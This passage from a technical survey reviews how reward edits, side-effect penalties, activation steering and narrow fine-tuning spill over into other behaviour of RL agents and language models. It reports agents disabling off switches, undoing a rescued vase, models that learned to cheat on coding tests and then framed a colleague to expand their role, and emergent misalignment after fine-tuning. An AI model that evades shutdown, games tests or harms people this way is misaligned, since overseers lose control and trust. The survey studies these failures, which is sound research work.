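| Adjusted, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Penalised for harm in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

With α = 0.5, the adjustment reduced violations to the level of random play, but the agent lost almost half its points. With an older method, which lowered the values of harmful actions during training, the agent kept 93% of its points and committed only slightly more violations. Run-time adjustment did better on some harms. With α = 1, killing fell to 50 and deception to 65, compared with 102 and 98 for the older method. Run-time adjustment also needs no retraining, so a designer can change the target at any time. Anyone else who controls the adjustment can do the same, and Mujtaba and colleagues used it to undo much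 of the older method's effect.

Part of the lost performance may come from averaging the trained agent's probabilities with the classifier's. At S, neither direction is harmful, so a good classifier would give each a probability of 50%. The agent's values of 9 and 7.2 translate into an 86% chance of going left. With α = 0.5, averaging lowers that chance to 68%, so the agent goes right more often even though nobody objected to going left. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results would avoid this, because equal probabilities from the classifier would then have no effect. The designer could also apply the adjustment only in specified states.

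The classifiers' false alarms can change other choices. The classifiers were right 89% of the time on average, but some harms were very rare. The data contained about 100 choices that involved killing and almost 20,000 that did not. At the average rates, a classifier would catch about 90 of the choices that involved killing and wrongly flag about 2,200 of the others.

Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, so steering against one often reduced the rest. But deception and spying tended to rise when killing and physical harm fell. They think this is because the games often let the agent choose a milder wrong, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. The agent doesn't have to plan this substitution, since deception may be the best remaining option in that scene. The new choice can then lead to scenes that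 the agent rarely reached before, where its old policy may cause a different kind of harm.

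## Penalising or asking about effects the objective leaves out

Most research on side effects concerns damage to the agent's surroundings rather than changes in its policy. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase because its only reward is for crossing a room quickly. If the robot's old policy already breaks the vase, a penalty for departing from that policy doesn't protect the vase, and it discourages harmless changes of route. Other penalties compare states of the world rather than policies.

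### Measuring damage without listing it

A designer cannot list everything a robot should leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied a general penalty. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β d(s_next; s′),

where s_next is the state that follows, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase because the detour costs little. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

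One choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps to y. The "unreachability" penalty is 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states x:

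d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose a robot can go anywhere in a room full of vases, nobody can mend a broken one, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this.

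Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i be the action value under the i-th of these, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Because of the division, the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. These rewards don't have to reflect anything people value. In small test worlds, five random rewards were enough, apparently because an action such as wedging a crate in a corner affects many goals.

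The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If an operator is about to switch the agent off, hiding increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that compared the world with one in which they had never acted. These agents disabled an off switch when the penalty covered only losses in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it covered all changes. But penalising all changes also discourages useful improvements.

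A third method pays the agent for remaining able to do whatever task comes next. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the bonus is

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps it takes to reach i from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Every state had the same chance of being the next goal.

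A second version of the bonus adds an imaginary agent that has done nothing since the start and is now in s′. The real agent earns the bonus for a goal only once both have reached it. In a deterministic world, this replaces V_i(s) with the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′), so the agent gains nothing by protecting goals that would have become unreachable anyway. In that case, the agent has the same incentives as under relative reachability with the same baseline.

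### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in five gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner, and the agent interferes if it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase. In Box, an agent taking the shortest path pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the two coin games, the agent can reach the coins sooner by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

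| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In Box, rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state fails because moving the box in any direction makes return impossible, so the agent has no reason to choose the safer direction. The exact future-task method ran out of memory in the largest game, and an agent using the approximation still caused about one side effect per episode there. The researchers designed these worlds to isolate particular faults, so the results give little evidence of how often such faults would occur elsewhere.

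### Spillover from the penalties

A side-effect penalty changes the rewards in many states at once, so it is a form of steering. In the 2018 version of Sushi, the designer had specified nothing about the diner's dish, and the agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it took the dish. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. With a penalty intended to prevent damage, based on relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, it took the dish, because many states would have become unreachable once the diner had eaten it.

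The agent can instead compare the present state with the state that would have resulted had it done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with no task reward, no policy earns a larger future-task bonus than doing nothing, because each goal contributes the smaller of its values from the two states and so never contributes more than it would for an idle agent.

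This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should let the visitor do so in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others. It would therefore need to know what the visitor was going to do, and it is unclear how it could know that outside a simulation.

This baseline also causes a new fault called offsetting. In another of the 2018 worlds, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it could fall and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This too is spillover, because the designer had specified the rescue but not what should happen afterwards.

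AUP avoids offsetting by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. It penalises the agent for the rescue once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase breaks a few steps later, when doing nothing would no longer save it. Turner and colleagues found a similar problem in a test where the agent had two steps in which to disable its off switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step should have incurred a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. The penalty was only 1, because an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second.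 The remedy is to compare what would happen if the agent stayed idle for many steps after each option.

Even this can fail to prevent a side effect, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted would close the door.

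| Baseline | Fault it avoids | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Undoing the rescue of the vase | Preventing events that others cause |
| Doing nothing since the start | Preventing events that others cause | Undoing useful work |
| Doing nothing at this step | Both of the above | Failing to prevent delayed damage |

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the second baseline, combined with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving for as long as the result lasts. If the agent earned a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase was whole, it would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

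Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

A heavy penalty can stop the agent from completing its task. In AUP's tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ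 while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Deriving a penalty from uncertainty about the reward

Why should an agent preserve its ability to do things nobody has asked for? Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, answer that the designer may later correct its reward. They assume that

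- the agent does not know the true reward function R, only how probable each candidate is;
- the designer reveals R in full at a random time that the agent cannot influence;
- until then, the agent learns nothing more about R, and the designer does not affect the world.

Once the agent knows R, it should simply optimise it. Before then, it should weigh the reward it expects to earn now against the value of the position it will be in when it learns R. If the designer reveals R with probability p at each step, the agent's best policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

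(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)],

where E averages over the candidates and V_R(s) is the state value under R. Dividing by 1 − p and subtracting a term for an idle agent gives

E[R(s)] − (p / (1 − p)) E[V_R(s∅) − V_R(s)],

where s∅ is the state that the idle agent would have reached by the same time. This resembles a side-effect penalty with a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. The agent should therefore take more care to keep its options open when it expects a correction soon.

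However, the idle agent's term is the same whatever the real agent does, so it cannot affect any choice. The formula rewards gains in ability as much as it penalises losses, as does the future-task bonus without a baseline, which led the agent to take the sushi. It therefore justifies preserving options, but not using a stepwise baseline or penalising gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty, and call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". They also warn that a real agent seeking more ability might prevent people from correcting it, a possibility their second assumption rules out.

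Researchers tested AUP by giving agents a new reward function at the tenth step and adding together their scores from before and after the change. AUP beat an ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions in a world with a crate that could get stuck, but on only 493 in a world with a pedestrian to avoid. The researchers do not know why the two worlds differed. When the true reward penalised the side effect itself, AUP did far better in both.

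### Asking which features may change

A general penalty treats a carpet the owner wants kept clean the same as one that is about to be thrown away. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the agent ask which changes are allowed. The designer describes the world as a list of features and marks some as free to change and others as locked. The agent treats the rest as locked until it learns otherwise, and finds the best policy that never visits a state in which a locked feature has changed.

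The algorithm asks only about features that could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The next three fastest open a door, and two of those first move a box, a different one each time. The carpet, the door and those two boxes are relevant because, for some set of answers, the robot's best route would change them. A third box and another door are irrelevant. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the algorithm needed to solve a planning problem for only five of them.

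If the agent can ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its known safe route is worth 2, a route over the carpet is worth 10 and one through the door is worth 7. If it asks about the carpet, its regret is at most 7 − 2 = 5, which happens when the owner would allow a change only to the door. If it asks about the door, its regret can reach 10 − 2 = 8, when the owner would allow a change only to the carpet. It therefore asks about the carpet, even if the owner is very unlikely to agree, because worst-case regret doesn't depend on how likely each answer is.

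This method assumes that the agent already has a safe policy to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers the case where it does not, and minimises the expected number of questions needed to find one or prove that none exists.

### Learning a penalty within a limit on lost reward

People may also object to some effects more than others. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use people's feedback to train a model that predicts the penalty for each action. The agent then minimises this penalty while keeping its expected task reward within a slack δ of the best possible.

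The designer finds the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects by solving the task twice, once normally and once without the harmful actions. This slack, δ, is the difference in value between the two solutions. If the second problem has no solution, the side effects are unavoidable and the designer has to choose a slack.

The standard planning method they describe enforces the slack by allowing an action only if it loses at most (1 − γ)δ relative to the best action in that state. With γ = 0.95 and a slack δ of 10, the limit is 0.5, which would rule out a single turn that loses 4, even though 4 is well within the slack. The agent may also use all the slack for very little benefit. In one of their examples, raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value reduces the penalty by only 3.

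They tested several kinds of feedback in simulations, including a task in which a robot pushes a box across a room with a rug. Feedback that gave exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, or strictly approved or disapproved of them, greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. The slack needed was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. Demonstrations worked less reliably because they gave no information about states the demonstrator did not visit. Feedback also helped less when the agent's state description left out the floor type, because the agent could not tell when it was on the rug.

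This method penalises single actions, but some harm depends on the whole journey. For example, a passenger may tolerate an occasional splash but not a car that speeds through puddles for more than a quarter of the trip. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn to classify whole journeys, then solve a constrained MDP that limits each class of side effect. Such a limit can bring back the spillover that a shared cost budget causes between unconnected states.

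### Inferring what the designer expected

The reward function itself contains evidence about states the designer did not mention. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the designer chose rewards that would produce acceptable behaviour if the designer's own beliefs about the robot were correct. The robot can then solve the task in the designer's model and draw two conclusions:

- If any optimal policy visits a state, the designer has not forbidden that state.
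- If some optimal policy avoids a state, the designer does not require a visit to it.

The states that no optimal policy visits might be forbidden, and those that every optimal policy visits might be required. The robot looks for a policy in its own, accurate model that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. If no such policy exists, it asks about the states that cause the conflict. Suppose the robot can use a moving walkway that the designer does not know about. The designer could not have objected to a route over it, so the robot treats the states that only this route visits as possibly forbidden and asks before relying on them.

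A linear program finds the policy and the questions. As printed, the program sets the minimum frequency of visits to required states at zero. Every policy meets that minimum, so a working version needs a small positive one.

On walkway grids of 11 by 11 squares, the method asked an average of about 14 questions and took 139 seconds. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, violated an average of 3.6 expectations on the same grids. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, with every feature marked as unknown, solved none of the test problems within 30 minutes. But the user was simulated by a program that knew the right answers, and the robot had complete knowledge of the designer's mistaken beliefs, which it would rarely have in practice.

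### What each method asks of the designer

All these methods need a model of the world or enough experience to learn its effects, but they differ in what else they need from people.

| Method | What the designer provides | What people have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, AUP, future tasks | A baseline and a weight | Nothing |
| Feature queries | A list of features, with some marked free or locked | A few questions about features |
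| Learned penalty with slack | A limit on lost reward, or acceptance of the computed one | Hundreds of judgements, or some demonstrations |
| Expectation Alignment | A model of the designer's own beliefs about the agent | Between 1 and 14 questions on average in the tests |

The first group of methods requires the least human input but cannot distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones. Feature queries suit a designer who can name the relevant objects but has not decided which ones matter. A learned penalty requires the most answers from people, but it can distinguish mild from severe harm.

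A designer can sometimes change the environment instead of steering the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues also had a simulated designer choose among 24 changes to the room where the robot pushed its box, such as laying a protective sheet over the rug. After seeing at most five runs, the designer could pick a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's policy. Other changes, such as blocking access to the rug, can force the robot to take a new route, and a permanent change may get in the way of other robots or later tasks.

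## Spillover through shared parameters in neural networks

Steering a neural network policy in one state can change its choice in another, even if the agent can never reach the first state from the second and no budget links the two. This happens because a network computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so an update meant for one state also alters its outputs for others. The shared parameters also let the network give reasonable outputs for states the agent has never visited. In a small problem, the agent can instead keep a table with one entry for each state and action, and each Q-learning update then changes only one entry, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

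Suppose the agent that does "fast" or "careful" work in A also works in a second room, D, from which it cannot reach A. In D, "fast" pays 10 and "careful" pays 9. Instead of a table, the agent uses a sum of two weights:

estimated value = weight for the action in any room + weight for the action in this room.

The designer cuts the reward for "fast" in A from 10 to 5 and retrains the agent only in A. Ordinary gradient training splits the correction of −5 equally between the two weights, so the estimate for "fast" in D falls by 2.5, to 7.5, and the agent switches to "careful" there. Solving the Bellman equation would have shown no effect on D.

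The value-preserving edit also fails here, although it guarantees that no other choice changes when the values are stored in a table. It lowers the value of "fast" in A from 10 to 9 and raises that of "careful" from 6 to 10. In D, the estimate for "fast" falls to 9.5 and that for "careful" rises to 11, so the agent again switches to "careful".

Practice with both actions in D would correct these estimates. More practice can therefore reduce spillover to states that only share weights with A, because it removes errors there. But it can increase spillover to the states that lead to A, because it helps the agent learn what an edit means for them.

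### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives early evidence of how far one update can reach. It compares copies of an agent's network one update apart and counts the states in which the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated Q, has changed. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for the agent DoubleDQN and about 6% for the agent R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded moves. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, their median guess was 1,000.

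Many of these changes were not improvements. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's score had levelled off.

Some of this churn could have been ordinary value propagation, in which a new estimate for one state changes the learning targets for earlier ones. To test this, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued under altered conditions. Churn changed little when they fixed the distribution of the training data. It also changed little when they used the actual rewards after each move as targets, which stopped estimates for one state from feeding into targets for another. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function.

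They also studied Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly. Exact value iteration in a table reached the best policy with an average of only 0.09 changes per state. They then moved step by step from a table to a deep network trained much like the Atari agents. Of the factors they varied, using a function approximator instead of a table correlated most strongly with churn.

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" proposes that rapid churn needs both a network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. The paper also constructs tabular problems with a lot of churn, so using a table does not rule out large changes. In the Atari agents, a training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn, as one would expect if small errors in the estimates were reversing choices between actions with similar values.

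*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn by comparison with a hypothetical network whose outputs change only in the states used for the update. This kind of churn occurs even when nobody edits the rewards, so a designer who retrains a network after an edit and compares the old and new policies will find changes that the edit did not cause. A fair comparison needs a second copy of the agent, trained for just as long on the old rewards.

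### Side effects of activation steering

In a language model, the state is roughly the text so far. There are far too many possible texts to check one by one, so researchers measure broad behaviours such as conciseness or refusal. One way to change a behaviour without retraining is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next:

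h′ = h + α n v.

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction associated with the behaviour, α is the strength of the steering and n is a scale for the layer. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, but side effects are likely because it adds the vector at every word of every prompt, and later layers use the same activations for many behaviours.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes others, using 67 behaviours and three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. They could reliably steer 52 of the behaviours in two models and 47 in the third. They steered each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. In the resulting cross-effect matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the average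 slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of steering towards behaviour i.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007. A single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

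The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Practitioners often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but it is the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Ong and colleagues found that a low similarity to a model's refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

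Their own forecast uses only text that the model has written without steering:

1. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe r_j that predicts the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where the steering vector would go in.
3. Forecast the effect of steering i on behaviour j as the inner product of W v_i and r_j.

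The map estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change affects the behaviour. The vector and the probe play different roles, so the forecast can differ between the two directions of a pair.

The table shows the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects for behaviours held out from fitting, across the three models. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

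| Method | Needs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between steering vectors | Steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Map and probes | Steering vector and unsteered text | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour | A measured matrix | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement | Steering the model | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The forecast predicts the direction of side effects better than their size. Among the tenth of side effects that it ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A behaviour's average response to other steering vectors predicted size better than the forecast did. The forecast can therefore help a designer decide what to test first, but with correlations below 0.4 it cannot replace the tests. The scores also depend on the judging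 model. A second model largely agreed with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, asked whether plain prompting would do less damage. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to make the model express a given concept, and they also measured the model's fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. Their main prompting method put a short instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request.

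Any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects on average. The table gives some results for the smaller model on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three qualities are scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
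| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last method averages activations with and without the concept and uses the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. Ong and colleagues made theirs the same way, so their matrix may show more side effects than a learned method would cause. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, although weak steering sometimes improved other qualities. Yang and colleagues also found that answers usually lost more relevance for prompts in other languages.

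Prompting has side effects too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were asked to change particular attributes of a text, such as its reading difficulty, they also changed others. Better prompts, choosing the best of several answers and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning helped to varying degrees, but side effects remained a problem.

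### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and its effects can spread far beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Later studies often measured this spillover with a handful of questions and a single score, which made it hard to separate from a general loss of ability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used tighter controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, leaving out every item from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with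 good answers.

If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The control models hardly shifted, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning in general.

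Ministral, at one extreme, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design that kept the fine-tuning method from reaching some components, so the model may have been harder to change rather than more robust. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used language models as judges.

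A narrow check can also miss the change. On the eight questions that many earlier studies used, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to reverse the misalignment with 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid reversal disappeared.

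Reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment as well. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague for a legal violation to expand their own role. This did not happen in models that never learned to cheat or in models trained on a version without the loopholes.

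Training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable largely prevented the spread, although the models still cheated. The coding problems and loopholes were the same with and without this prompt, so they alone cannot explain the difference. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents. Its answers then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. The model's stated views were therefore a poor predictor of how the effects of later training would spread.

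There are two main explanations for why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on other tasks. The model may infer from bad examples what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitate that author everywhere. Alternatively, training may happen to change parameters that also control unrelated behaviour. Both explanations require the narrow task to share something with the other tasks.

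*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for this shared part in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-cautious differences to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

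This is strong evidence that the shared directions matter in that model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the method did not separate learning the advice from generalising it.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a small number of language models' parameters to zero before fine-tuning the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but they became much less misaligned elsewhere than models fine-tuned without this step. Zeroing parameters chosen using one topic often reduced the spread of misalignment from another, while zeroing random parameters did not.

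Researchers may be able to predict which prompts narrow fine-tuning will affect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. They built it from 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models, and it also worked on models outside the training set. Such descriptions could provide a quick first check before a full evaluation.

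### Tests that separate the two causes

A changed choice looks the same whether it came through transitions or through shared parameters. Three tests can tell them apart.

| Test | Spillover through transitions | Spillover through shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the same model in a table | Remains | Disappears |
| Cut the link to the edited state | Disappears | Remains |
| Remove the incentive to plan ahead | Disappears | Remains |

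In the first test, the designer solves the problem exactly before and after the edit. Penalising "fast" in A changes the exact solution at S, where the agent can choose to go to A, but not in D. If a network changes its choice in both S and D, the change in D must come from the network.

To keep the edit from changing the value of going left from S, the designer can end the episode with a reward of 10, A's old value, whenever the agent reaches A from S, and train the agent in A separately. Going left is then worth 9 both before and after the edit. If the network still switches to going right, but a copy trained for as long on the old rewards does not, shared parameters caused the switch.

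*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes another way to cut the link, called context swapping. Several learners move through copies of the same environment and change places after each step, so each learner's action affects the state that another learner faces next. This works only if the copies do not influence one another.

In the third test, the agent receives reward only for its immediate choice. The rewards at S are fixed to match the old action values, as in the MONA example. The edit does not change these rewards, so planning gives the agent no reason to switch actions.

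Researchers have tested only a few of the findings this way. Schaul and colleagues used a table instead of a network in Catch, and in Atari they stopped estimates from passing between states. Their results support the view that the network is the main source of churn when rewards are fixed, but they did not test the effect of editing the rewards.

Of the experiments on language models, the loan experiment with MONA comes closest to the third test. It traced the hidden signals of nationality to a later reward, but it did not test the effect of editing a reward either.

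None of the studies of activation steering or emergent misalignment described here used any of the three tests, so there is no basis for attributing their results to transitions. Most of their designs also make that explanation unlikely. Activation steering involves no new rewards, and Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their models on fixed answers, without rewards or later states. Jose and Stastny did use rewards, so their case is less clear. Their coding problems did not lead to the situations in which they later tested the models, but they did not check whether a model treated training and later use as parts of one longer task.

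Ruling out transitions as the cause would not show which shared parameters were responsible. Orgad and colleagues' experiments address that question more directly. Shared parameters could also explain the changes in Xu's retrained vision-language models, even without ties between optimal actions.

Transitions and shared parameters can also cause spillover together. In a problem small enough for a table, a designer can estimate the effect of each by solving the table before and after the rewards are edited, then training one network on the old rewards and another on the new ones. Changes in the table's solution come from transitions, while changes that appear only in the network trained on the new rewards, and recur when the designer repeats the training, come from how the network learns.
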